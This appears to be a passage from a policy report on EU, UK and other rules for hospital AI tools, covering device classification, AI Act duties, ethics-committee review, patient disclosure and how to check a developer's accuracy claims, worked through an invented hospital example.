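- The device satisfies the MDR's relevant safety and performance requirements.
- The hospital does not transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- Staff build and use it under an appropriate quality management system.
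- The hospital documents why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.
- It records the design, intended purpose and performance data, and publishes a declaration that identifies the device.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

Suppose the invented hospital's data team wants to write its own tool because the commercial one would produce 3,920 false alerts a year. To justify this, the hospital would need to know how well the available products perform for patients like its own. It would also need performance data for the new tool. Its own patients are the obvious source because nobody else may use the tool, and a neighbouring hospital that is a separate legal entity could not simply copy it.

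### Two ways to become high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a second set of rules. It applies to developers who sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act calls these developers "providers" and the organisations that use their systems "deployers". Its heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

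Device law is one way an AI system can become high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the label covers an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most diagnostic software meets this condition because Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or above, but some class I devices do not.

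In July 2026 lawmakers narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health. *EU AI Act Omnibus* (Roussanov, 2026) suggests this could help the makers of AI features that support clinical workflows or optimise a device's performance. It should make little difference to a diagnostic product sold on its own, because the AI system is itself the device. Software that reorders a radiologist's queue would probably not qualify for the exclusion either, since a fault could leave a brain bleed unread for hours.

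An AI system can also be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III. Point 5(d) covers systems that prioritise emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", whatever their device class. A hospital that builds its own emergency triage tool comes under the Act and takes on the developer's duties as well as its own. A hospital-built tool that reads scans in an outpatient clinic would probably not be high-risk, because no notified body assesses it (confirm).

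The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if they profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's health, so a tool that scores each patient's urgency from their records almost certainly profiles people.

### What developers and hospitals will have to do

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set most of the requirements for a high-risk system. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical and clinical setting where the developer intends it to be used. Developers must look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

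Before release, the developer must choose metrics and thresholds and then test the system against them. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The design must let the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override its output or stop it. A screen that shows only a warning, with no way to dismiss it, would not meet that standard.

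Article 26 puts these duties on the hospital:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the developer and the authorities if it may present a risk;
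- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell staff and their representatives before using the system at work;
- for Annex III systems that help make decisions about people, tell those people.

The duty on input data comes closest to requiring local validation. At the invented hospital, it would cover laboratory results in different units from those the tool expects, or vital signs that triage nurses often leave out. But the hospital could check all its inputs without learning whether the tool finds 85% of ill patients or 60%.

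### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it. In healthcare, the duty applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, so it covers most hospitals that treat publicly funded patients. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so a hospital must assess an emergency triage tool but not an image reader that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even if a mistake by the image reader would do more harm.

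The assessment must describe:

1. the hospital processes in which staff will use the system;
2. how long and how often they will use it;
3. the groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. the arrangements for human oversight;
6. what the hospital will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

Under the third and fourth items, the invented hospital might name patients over 80, whose symptoms can be less typical, and patients who cannot describe their symptoms in the local language. It would have to consider what happens to the 120 ill patients a year whom the tool misses, and it should also consider the patients who wait longer while staff respond to false alerts. The Act does not require the hospital to measure how the missed cases divide between groups, so its assessment could list the right groups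 without giving figures for any of them.

The hospital must send the results of its assessment to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer. That saves work, but a developer will not know the hospital's staffing or complaints procedure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, also lets hospitals refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. It requires the EU's AI Office to produce a template.

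### The new dates, and what applies until then

The Digital Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its main effect on hospitals is to delay high-risk duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Lawmakers wrote that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old dates would raise costs without justification.

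| Tool | Why it is high-risk | Duties start | Rights assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial image reader, class IIa or above | Medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Commercial emergency triage tool, class IIa or above | Medical device and Annex III | 2 December 2027, on a cautious reading | Yes |
| Emergency triage tool the hospital built | Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Image reader the hospital built | Probably not high-risk (confirm) | None | No |

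The second row should be read with caution because the Omnibus has no express rule on the start date for a tool that is high-risk on both grounds. A hospital planning for such a tool should work to the earlier date. The Omnibus does require the developer to have the tool assessed under the procedure in device law.

Older tools may be exempt for much longer. If a developer sells even one unit of a system in the EU before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers the hospital's duties, so a hospital could buy a diagnostic tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and have no duties under Article 26. But for systems intended for public authorities, the developer and the organisation using them must comply by 2 August 2030. Public hospitals should check whether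 national law counts them as public authorities.

The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers do not have to meet the same requirement twice. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act but not Articles 26 and 27, so the Commission cannot use it to reduce hospitals' duties.

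Until the new dates, hospitals and developers must still comply with the MDR and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), including the data protection impact assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The regulation gives large-scale processing of health data as an example, and a tool that scores patients at 40,000 visits a year would normally need an assessment. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

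The AI Act also now requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, although the Omnibus removed any suggestion that they must guarantee a particular level of understanding. Developers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This requirement affects most symptom checkers based on language models.

A provision in the Omnibus also makes some bias audits easier to justify in law, but does not require them. Hospitals may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must first establish that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. They must also restrict access, document their reasons and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period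 ends. They may not pass the data to other parties, so a hospital relying on this provision would have to analyse the records itself rather than send them to the developer.

### The device law reform

The Commission's reform proposal could undo part of this arrangement. According to Taylor Wessing, it would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. It would also change how the rules class software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). A tool moved to a lower class might no longer need assessment by a notified body, in which case it would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act on the ground that it is a medical device.

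Parliament tried to make a similar change during the Omnibus negotiations by moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that the tools would keep the high-risk label but lose the duties attached to it. The text of the Omnibus supports that objection, since almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products, and Article 26 is not among the provisions that do. Industry groups wanted the change because developers would then follow only one set of rules. Device law could in principle take over the developer's duties, but it is poorly suited to the hospital's, because it mainly regulates those who make and sell products.

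The final Omnibus left medical devices where they were in the AI Act, but the device reform has reopened the question. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members have a financial stake, since they earn money from such checks. The Omnibus dates stand until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

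### Britain

In Great Britain, a developer must register a medical device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before selling it. Registration records what the device is and who is responsible for it, but the MHRA does not test the product at that stage. British law still follows the older EU directives, which let developers certify much diagnostic software themselves as class I. The MHRA plans to raise the class of some software (confirm). It also accepts CE-marked devices for now (confirm the end dates), so a buyer can ask whether a notified body has reviewed the product under the stricter EU MDR. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

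The National Health Service (NHS) in England adds two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the developer and DCB0160 to the deploying organisation. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the software is safe enough to use. The developer gives its safety documents to the hospital. Before the software goes live, the hospital must then consider what could go wrong in its own wards and with its own computer systems. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so the current versions may differ from this description.

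A hazard log lists each way in which the software could contribute to harm. An entry for the invented hospital might look like this, using the example risk matrix published with the standards, in which 1 is the lowest risk and 5 the highest:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool does not flag a patient who has the illness |
| Possible cause | Unusual symptoms, a missing laboratory result, or a threshold set too high |
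| Possible harm | Staff read the lack of an alert as reassurance and treat the patient late; the patient could die |
| Initial risk | Severity major, likelihood high: 4 |
| Controls | Nurses triage every patient as before; the tool can raise a patient's priority but never lower it; training covers missed cases |
| Evidence for the controls | Test of the live software settings; monthly review of patients diagnosed without an alert |
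| Remaining risk | Severity major, likelihood low: 3 |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer |

A rating of 3 is acceptable on this matrix only if reducing the risk further is impractical, so the safety officer would have to explain why the hospital could not do more. Likelihood here means the likelihood of harm, not of a missed alert. The tool would miss ten ill patients a month by the developer's figures, but nurses and doctors will recognise many of them without it. The hospital can only guess how many until it reviews its own cases.

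NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a questionnaire that the developer completes. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, compatibility with other systems, and usability and accessibility. The developer submits the DCB0129 documents for the clinical safety part. A developer can meet the criteria without any results from the buyer's patients. British data protection law separately requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, as the GDPR does in the EU.

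These rules may change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise it on a new framework. The commission called for evidence from December 2025 to February 2026 and was due to make recommendations during 2026 (its latest output needs confirming). Its recommendations will not bind hospitals or developers unless ministers, the MHRA or NHS England act on them.

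### WHO guidance, Australia and South Korea

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes non-binding guidance on AI for health. Its 2021 report sets out six ethical principles, including safety, transparency and equity. A 2023 publication on regulation recommends that developers validate a tool on data independent of those used to build it, from patients like those it will serve. WHO's 2024 guidance on large generative models calls for independent audits and impact assessments after release when organisations deploy such models on a large scale. A hospital can use these documents to write its own policy, but a developer's claim to follow WHO guidance does not show that its tool is authorised.

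In Australia, a developer must generally enter medical device software in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before supplying it. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) sets the software's class by how serious the illness is and whether the software informs a clinician or makes the diagnosis itself. As in the United States, decision support software can be exempt from entry if it only supports a health professional's judgement and does not analyse medical images or signals from other devices. Its developer must still notify the TGA and meet basic safety and performance requirements. In December 2025 the federal government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of a general AI act, though this may have changed since. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care has published guidance for hospitals on the clinical use of AI, but the guidance does not legally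 require them to test each tool locally.

South Korea has both a device law for digital products and a general AI law. The Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025, requires developers to obtain authorisation from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety or a body it designates, depending on risk. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats AI in medical devices as "high-impact". Businesses that supply such AI must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, and be able to explain the main basis of its results. They must also make an effort to assess its effect on fundamental rights, a weaker duty than the EU's. Government guidance appears to treat a hospital that only uses an authorised device as a user, not an AI business, so most of these duties fall on the supplier (confirm).

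### Who must test on local patients

| System | Hospital's main duty before first use | Must it test on its own patients? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | No general duty |
| EU, commercial tool | Data protection assessment; from December 2027, a rights assessment for emergency triage | Not expressly |
| EU, tool the hospital built | Show that the device meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements | In effect, yes |
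| England | Safety case and hazard log under DCB0160 | Not expressly, but it must show that its controls work |
| Australia | No general AI-specific duty | No general duty |
| South Korea | Few duties if it only uses an authorised device (confirm) | No general duty |

Hospitals in the EU that write their own software have the clearest duty to produce performance evidence. A hospital that buys a tool can usually rely on the developer's figures. England comes closest to requiring local evidence for commercial tools. A clinical safety officer there who rates the likelihood of harm as "low" has to give a reason, and a sensitivity measured at another hospital is weak justification.

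## When an ethics committee must approve, and what ethics review adds

Device law and discrimination law apply to a tool whether or not anyone studies it, but ethics committee review is required only for research on people or their data.

### Research, quality improvement and ordinary care

The main American regulation on research with people, known as the Common Rule, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS tells hospitals to answer four questions in order:

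1. Is the activity research?
2. Does it involve human subjects, meaning living people whom the investigators interact with or whose identifiable private information they obtain?
3. Does the research qualify for an exemption?
4. Does HHS conduct or support the research, or has the institution formally agreed to apply the rules to it?

The Common Rule requires IRB review only if a project is research, involves human subjects, does not qualify for an exemption, and is conducted or supported by HHS or otherwise covered by an institution's federal assurance. Most quality improvement projects do not need review because they are not research. According to HHS guidance quoted by the University of Illinois, the rules do not cover a project that only puts a practice into effect to improve care and collects data about it "for clinical, practical, or administrative purposes". A plan to publish is neither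 necessary nor sufficient to make a project research.

HHS also says a project might count as both quality improvement and research if a hospital introduces "an untested clinical intervention" to improve care and collects patients' outcomes to establish scientifically how well it works. HHS's examples of quality improvement alone all involve practices with some supporting evidence, such as a procedure known to reduce prescribing errors. A newly bought AI tool may have no such evidence.

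The FDA separately defines a clinical investigation, which Marshall University quotes as any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a device, and one or more human subjects. UNC's *Quality Assurance and Quality Improvement FAQs* (2022) tells the university's researchers that assessing a device's effectiveness is a clinical investigation under FDA rules. Read literally, that could cover a hospital's test of a diagnostic tool for its own use. A hospital should ask its IRB for a written decision before testing a device.

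British policy similarly defines research as an attempt to derive "generalisable or transferable" new knowledge by sound methods. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research approvals in England, distinguishes this from service evaluation, which judges the care a service currently provides. According to the Health Research Authority (2017), a service evaluation involves only treatments already in use, which the clinician and patient have chosen. It does not allocate patients to a treatment or need ethics committee review. An older NHS leaflet, *Defining Research*, adds that a service evaluation uses only treatments with a firm basis of support, and that any project with randomisation is research.

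A tool that has not yet been deployed fits this category poorly because it is not part of current care. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the Health Research Authority promises clearer rules on when evaluating or introducing AI counts as research, including an updated online decision tool. The work runs until 2028.

### Five ways to start using the same tool

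| What the hospital does | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the tool on past records | Usually quality improvement if the hospital only wants to make its own decision. If it is research, the Common Rule does not require IRB review where investigators cannot readily identify the patients | Often service evaluation if the purpose is local. Research on NHS data needs Health Research Authority approval even if the data are anonymous, but not always a committee |
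| Runs a silent trial, with the output hidden from staff | Depends on the purpose, as above; FDA rules may also apply | Some NHS trusts treat it as service evaluation |
| Randomly assigns patients to care with or without the tool | Almost always research that needs IRB review | Research, which normally needs a committee |
| Introduces the tool in stages and measures outcomes | Either, depending on whether the hospital is trying to establish that an untested tool works | Service evaluation if clinicians have already chosen the tool; research if the hospital draws lots for the order in which wards start |
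| Buys the tool and uses it without studying it | No IRB review | No committee |

The second row can be hard to apply. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool silently on 13,802 chest X-rays at seven NHS trusts in Greater Manchester. The trusts approved the work as a service evaluation, without review by an ethics committee, because staff could not see the output and patients' care did not change.

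Those are good reasons to think the risk was low, but a low-risk project can still be research. The tool was not yet part of care, and the paper presents its method as a "scalable model" for other hospitals, so another trust could reasonably have called the same project research. At least one author also worked for the tool's developer, a conflict of interest that a committee would have asked about.

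The Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah did consult its IRB about a live tool. *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction* describes how the institute used software from Flatiron Health to help staff find patients who might benefit from hospital-level care at home. The University of Utah's IRB decided that this was quality improvement and needed no oversight. Another IRB could have given more weight to HHS's "untested clinical intervention" example and decided the opposite.

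Randomising patients is enough to make a project research in Britain, but not quite in the United States. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) describes a clinical trial as "a research study" that assigns people to interventions and evaluates the effects on their health, so a project that assigns patients must also be research to count as a trial. But a hospital that randomises patients to find out whether a tool helps them would struggle to argue that its purpose is administrative.

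### Why the careful hospital needs permission

The invented hospital doesn't need an ethics committee's approval to switch on its tool for all 40,000 visits and measure nothing. It does need approval to randomly assign half the visits to care with the tool and compare how soon ill patients receive treatment, even though this trial would expose half as many patients to the tool and show whether it works.

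*Defining research* (2008), an NHS leaflet, explains the reason for the distinction. Audit and service evaluation carry at most minimal risk, which hospitals can control in other ways. Research may carry more risk and may give a clinician a conflict of interest, because a doctor who is also an investigator wants an answer to the research question as well as the best outcome for the patient.

But the leaflet's reasoning works only if ordinary care uses treatments supported by evidence. A hospital that buys an untested tool for routine use has no such evidence, and its patients face the same uncertainty as they would in a trial, without anyone learning from it. The rules also give the hospital an incentive to measure less, or to describe a study as an evaluation. British policy partly guards against this because a badly designed research project is still subject to the rules, but the policy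 does not affect a hospital that does no study at all.

### What a committee asks that an accuracy test does not

An accuracy test at the invented hospital would find 3,920 false alerts a year. An ethics committee would also ask who is worse off because of them. If each alert takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, nurses spend about 650 hours a year on patients who do not have the illness, while other patients, whom the tool may never help, wait longer.

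A committee would also ask what happens to patients whom a tool ranks low. Bramley and colleagues estimated that, at the settings their clinicians preferred, the tool would move about 22% of chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Assuming 1% of the patients had a cancer visible on X-ray, that group would include 132 of the 138 cancers, and the other six would be in the rest of the queue. The sensitivity of about 96% doesn't measure how much longer those six patients would wait. A committee could make approval conditional on a maximum wait for every X-ray.

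Another concern is who is responsible for errors. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop at Oxford University where researchers and ethics committee members discussed systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Some participants argued that researchers accept responsibility for a system's results when they decide to use it. By the same logic, a hospital that puts such a tool into routine care should name in advance the person who answers for its errors, so that the doctor and the developer cannot each shift the blame.

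The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives IRBs a list of questions on these subjects. The centre, based at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, wrote it with a task force that included ethicists, IRB staff and people from technology and drug companies. Some questions are technical, such as whether the algorithm keeps changing as it receives new data. Others concern whether clinicians will check the output before it affects a patient, and whether patients need a mobile device, internet access or digital skills to use the tool.

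The framework also covers fair use of data. Participants should understand that even if they leave the study, a developer cannot remove their data from an algorithm already trained on it. At the invented hospital, a committee might find that the contract lets the developer keep the records of all 40,000 visits to improve its product. That use goes beyond testing the tool, and patients gave the information to receive care.

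In England, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Step 5* says that technology development can count as research. Researchers outside a patient's direct care team need the patient's explicit consent to receive confidential information. If getting consent is impossible or highly impractical, they can apply for legal permission to go ahead without it. An impact assessment would address some of the same issues, but the organisation that wants the tool usually writes it.

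### A framework in three stages

McCradden, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning*, spread these questions over a tool's development. Most of the authors worked at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They divide the work into three stages:

1. **Exploratory data access.** Researchers use existing records to look for patterns and build a model. The main ethical questions concern privacy and whether the use of the records is justified.
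2. **Silent evaluation.** The model runs on current patients, but clinicians do not see its output. The hospital learns how it performs before it can influence anyone's care.
3. **Prospective clinical evaluation.** Clinicians see the output and may act on it, so patients can now benefit or come to harm. The study may be observational or a controlled trial.

The framework adapts ordinary research ethics to machine learning, so a committee does not have to treat a search through old records like a drug trial. Doing the stages in order also ensures that someone has checked the tool under the same conditions, without risk to patients, before it can affect them.

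A hospital that buys a finished product can skip the first stage, because the developer has built the model, but the second and third stages are still useful. However, the framework covers only systematic study, so none of its stages applies to a hospital that never studies its tool.

### Whether to tell patients, and whether they can refuse

Many patients do not know whether AI was used in their care. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares two American surveys from 2026. In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults, 16% said a health provider had used AI in their care, 37% thought none had and 46% did not know. The American Medical Association found that 81% of physicians used AI in their practices. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 81% includes 9% who were not sure which uses their practices had adopted, and the association's list of 17 uses was broad. *Most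 Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports from the same Pew survey that most people want to be told.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, argues that American consent law should require doctors to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis. In many states, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding about care. Courts have already treated the identity of the decision-maker as important when, for example, a different surgeon operates or a trainee takes part. Rodriguez argues that the same principle applies to AI once it is more than a background tool. Under the proposed rule, the doctor would have to acknowledge the AI's role but not explain how it works, and the patient could not insist on a diagnosis without AI.

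It is hard to decide when a part becomes "meaningful". Software that marks a possible tumour for the radiologist probably qualifies. Software that reorders the queue is a less clear case, because it gives no diagnosis but can determine whether a patient's scan is read today or next week. There is also a practical objection to telling patients about every tool, since a hospital may use dozens and a long list on an admission form would tell patients little about the one that affected them. Even in research, the MRCT Center asks committees to consider whether disclosure is needed when the AI is a fixed part of a device and the study does not change it.

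Patients may also want less than a full account. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, but human oversight was what persuaded them. A useful notice might therefore be short enough for a sign in an emergency department, stating what the tool does, whether a clinician checks its output and whom to ask for a second look.

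Letting patients refuse the tool is harder than telling them about it. The hypothetical hospital could exclude a patient's record from the tool, but it would still move flagged patients ahead of that person, so refusing would not restore the queue as it was before the tool. It is more useful for a patient to refuse to let the tool's output decide their care and to ask a nurse to reassess them.

According to HHS, an IRB can approve a study and waive individual consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare, the research would not be practicable without the waiver and, where appropriate, patients receive information afterwards. The MRCT Center suggests that even when a study meets these conditions, the IRB should consider whether the use of AI is a reason to seek consent.

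### The case against prior review

The most serious objection is that patients go without a useful tool while a committee considers it. Suppose the invented hospital's tool would lead staff to treat 170 of its 680 correctly flagged patients sooner each year. A two-month review would then delay treatment for about 28 patients, some of whom could die if they had an illness such as sepsis.

However, the hospital does not know that the figure is 170 until somebody measures it. Nurses may already recognise nearly all of the 680, and the false alerts may delay care for other urgent patients. Evidence that such tools help patients has also been limited. *Clinical deployment environments* counted 358 evaluations of machine learning for health among about 350,000 studies on the ClinicalTrials.gov register in 2020, and only 66 of them were randomised. There are surely more now, but a buyer still has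 to check whether any of them tested the tool on offer.

Later improvements can also make up for a short delay. If the hospital plans to replace the tool in five years, a two-month review takes up 2 of 60 months of use. The review is worthwhile if it increases the average monthly benefit by about 3.4%, for instance by leading the hospital to set a better threshold. This calculation counts only the total benefit, though, and the 28 patients who miss earlier treatment gain nothing from later improvements. The objection is therefore strongest when good trials at similar hospitals have already shown a benefit. It is weaker when the review can run alongside work that the hospital must do anyway, such as connecting the tool to its records.

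Ethics review is also only one cause of delay. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that fewer than 6% of AI studies in the NHS reach routine use. It attributes this to poor data systems, organisational problems, regulation and ethical frameworks that have not kept up.

A second objection is that committees do not understand the technology. The Health Research Authority acknowledged in *AI and the HRA* that its committee members needed "a wider working knowledge of AI" to challenge what they were reviewing. In *Streamlining Data-Driven Research (SDDR)*, also from the Authority, an applicant complains that changing one letter of code requires a new approval. A committee that delays harmless changes and misses a badly chosen threshold would be worse than no committee, because the hospital would cite its approval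 as evidence of safety.

Committee members can make many of their decisions without understanding neural networks. For example, they can ask how long an unflagged patient will wait. They can take advice on technical questions, and participants in the Oxford workshop suggested a standing list of AI experts for committees to consult. The MRCT Center recommends agreeing in advance which changes to an algorithm need a new review, and this would deal with the applicant's complaint. The hospital can help by submitting the number of missed cases and false alerts it expects, which a committee can judge more easily than an AUROC. These measures help little if the committee cannot find an expert independent of the developer.

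Critics can also point out that no ethics committee approved the care the tool would replace, so rules that require approval only for the new tool favour current practice, however bad it is. Nurses make mistakes in triage, and Bramley and colleagues cite a census of British radiology departments that linked staff shortages to unacceptable delays in diagnosis.

That is a good reason for a committee to compare the tool with current care instead of with perfection. The comparison is still necessary, because a poor service can get worse. Software errors can also spread further than human ones. A nurse who underestimates one elderly patient's illness may recognise the next one's, but a model with the same weakness will repeat the error wherever hospitals use it.

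*Clinical deployment environments* argues that hospital algorithms often suit one institution and keep changing, so no single test can show that they will keep working, and hospitals need rapid, continuous evaluation instead. This counts against relying on a single approval before first use, but a committee can approve a monitoring plan and specify which results would stop the tool's use. The argument also exposes a weakness in the definition of research, because the more local a hospital's evaluation is, the less likely it is to need committee approval.

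Matching the depth of review to the risk would narrow much of the disagreement. American rules already allow this for research. Some studies are exempt, and one experienced IRB member can review others that carry minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. Participants at Oxford warned that committees might be too strict with AI because it is new, and argued that committees should not decide how closely to look based only on whether AI is involved. But someone still has to judge the risk before choosing the level of review, and the risk may depend on things nobody has tested, such as whether nurses become less watchful when the tool gives no alert. The American rules also apply only to research, so for routine use a hospital would have to sort its tools by risk in its own governance review.

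### When going without prior review is defensible

Neither side has an agreed list of acceptable cases, but their arguments lead to different answers for different tools:

| Planned use | If lost benefit matters most | If prior protection matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Good trials at similar hospitals show a benefit, local validation agrees, and clinicians check every result | Defensible, because delay has a known cost | Defensible if the hospital's governance review covers disclosure, responsibility and data |
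| The tool can only raise a patient's priority; local validation is good, but there are no trials | Defensible with close monitoring | Defensible only if the hospital also limits how long unflagged patients wait |
| The tool can lower a patient's priority or send them home | Defensible only if current care is clearly worse, or there is none | Not defensible |
| Nobody has tested the tool on local patients | Hard to defend, because the benefit is a guess | Not defensible |

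When the law classes a project as research that needs a committee, neither argument lets the hospital skip it.

The two sides differ most over the third row. Where patients wait days to see anyone, a tool that sends some of them elsewhere might save lives by freeing staff for the others. But if it wrongly sends a patient home, that patient may get no second assessment, and hospital staff may never learn what happened. The case for prior review is stronger here because the people at risk are the least able to notice or correct the mistake.

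A hospital can ask an ethics committee for advice even when the law does not require it to. If the committee reviews only research, the governance group can ask the same questions itself. The MRCT Center wrote its framework for IRBs but says other oversight bodies can adapt it.

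## Checking the developer's evidence before buying

The invented hospital has been using the developer's own figures of 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Before signing a contract, it should find out how the developer obtained them and whether they apply to the hospital's planned use. This requires documents but no patient data, so a hospital can do it while still comparing products.

### Fixing the intended use in one sentence

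The reviewer starts by writing a sentence that names the patient, the moment, the decision and the user. The invented hospital might write: "When an adult's first blood results arrive in the emergency department, the tool helps the triage nurse decide whether a doctor should see that patient at once." The reviewer then compares each part with the developer's study, which might look like this:

| Part | The hospital's plan | The developer's study |
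|---|---|---|
| Patient | Adults in the emergency department | Adults already admitted to a ward |
| Moment | When the first blood results arrive | Any time before the diagnosis |
| Decision | Whether a doctor sees the patient at once | None; researchers only compared scores with diagnoses |
| User | Triage nurse | Nobody who was treating patients |

This study does not support the hospital's plan. Ward patients have had more tests than people who have just arrived, and a score calculated an hour before diagnosis uses more information than one calculated on arrival. The study may still justify a local test, but the hospital should not expect 85% in its own emergency department.

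The reviewer should also note what the tool predicts and how far ahead. A score that predicts death within 30 days may be little help in deciding who needs treatment within the hour.

### Faults that inflate reported accuracy

If a developer divides its records by visit rather than by patient, some patients may appear in both the training data and the test data. Suppose 30% of the ill patients in the test also appear in the training data, and the tool finds 95% of them but only 81% of the others. Its overall sensitivity in the test is still 85%. At the invented hospital, where every patient is new to the tool, it would miss 152 ill patients a year instead of 120. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review that found that this kind of data leakage, along with contaminated test sets, had inflated results in many sciences. The buyer should ask whether the developer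 separated the data by patient, and whether it also tested the tool at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

Information from the future can also leak into a test. The stored record may include a discharge code or a note written after the diagnosis, which would not have been available when the tool was supposed to make its prediction. Developers can prevent this by testing on the record as it stood at that moment.

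A subtler fault remains even when every input was recorded before the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many inputs exist only because a clinician already suspects something. For example, a doctor who is worried about sepsis orders a lactate test. Using that order is not leakage, because it is in the record before the tool makes its prediction, but the tool may do little more than repeat the doctor's suspicion.

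Suppose staff at the invented hospital already suspect the illness in 600 of the 800 ill patients. The tool flags 552 of those 600 (92%) and 128 of the other 200 (64%). Overall, it flags 680 of the 800 ill patients (85%), but it finds only 64% of those whom staff don't yet suspect, for whom an early warning would matter most.

A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on what clinicians already suspect. Yang and colleagues cite research on about 42.9 million hospital admissions in which models used only administrative data and records of what staff did. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, these models came close to the published performance of models that used the full record. In a test of an early sepsis model from the health record supplier Epic, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers left out predictions made after the first sign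 of treatment planning. Leaving out those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so clinicians' suspicions may not account for the whole drop. An updated version lost only about 0.02 in a similar comparison, so a buyer has to check each product and version.

The buyer should ask when staff recorded each important input, when it became visible and whether they collected it routinely. The developer should then report how accurate the tool was before a sign, chosen in advance, that staff suspected illness, such as the first order for a blood culture, and repeat the analysis with a different sign. Removing test orders from the inputs is not enough, because a worried nurse may also measure blood pressure more often. A tool that fails this check could still help rank patients whom staff already suspect are ill, if the hospital limits it to that use. Yang and colleagues proposed these checks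 but did not test them on new data.

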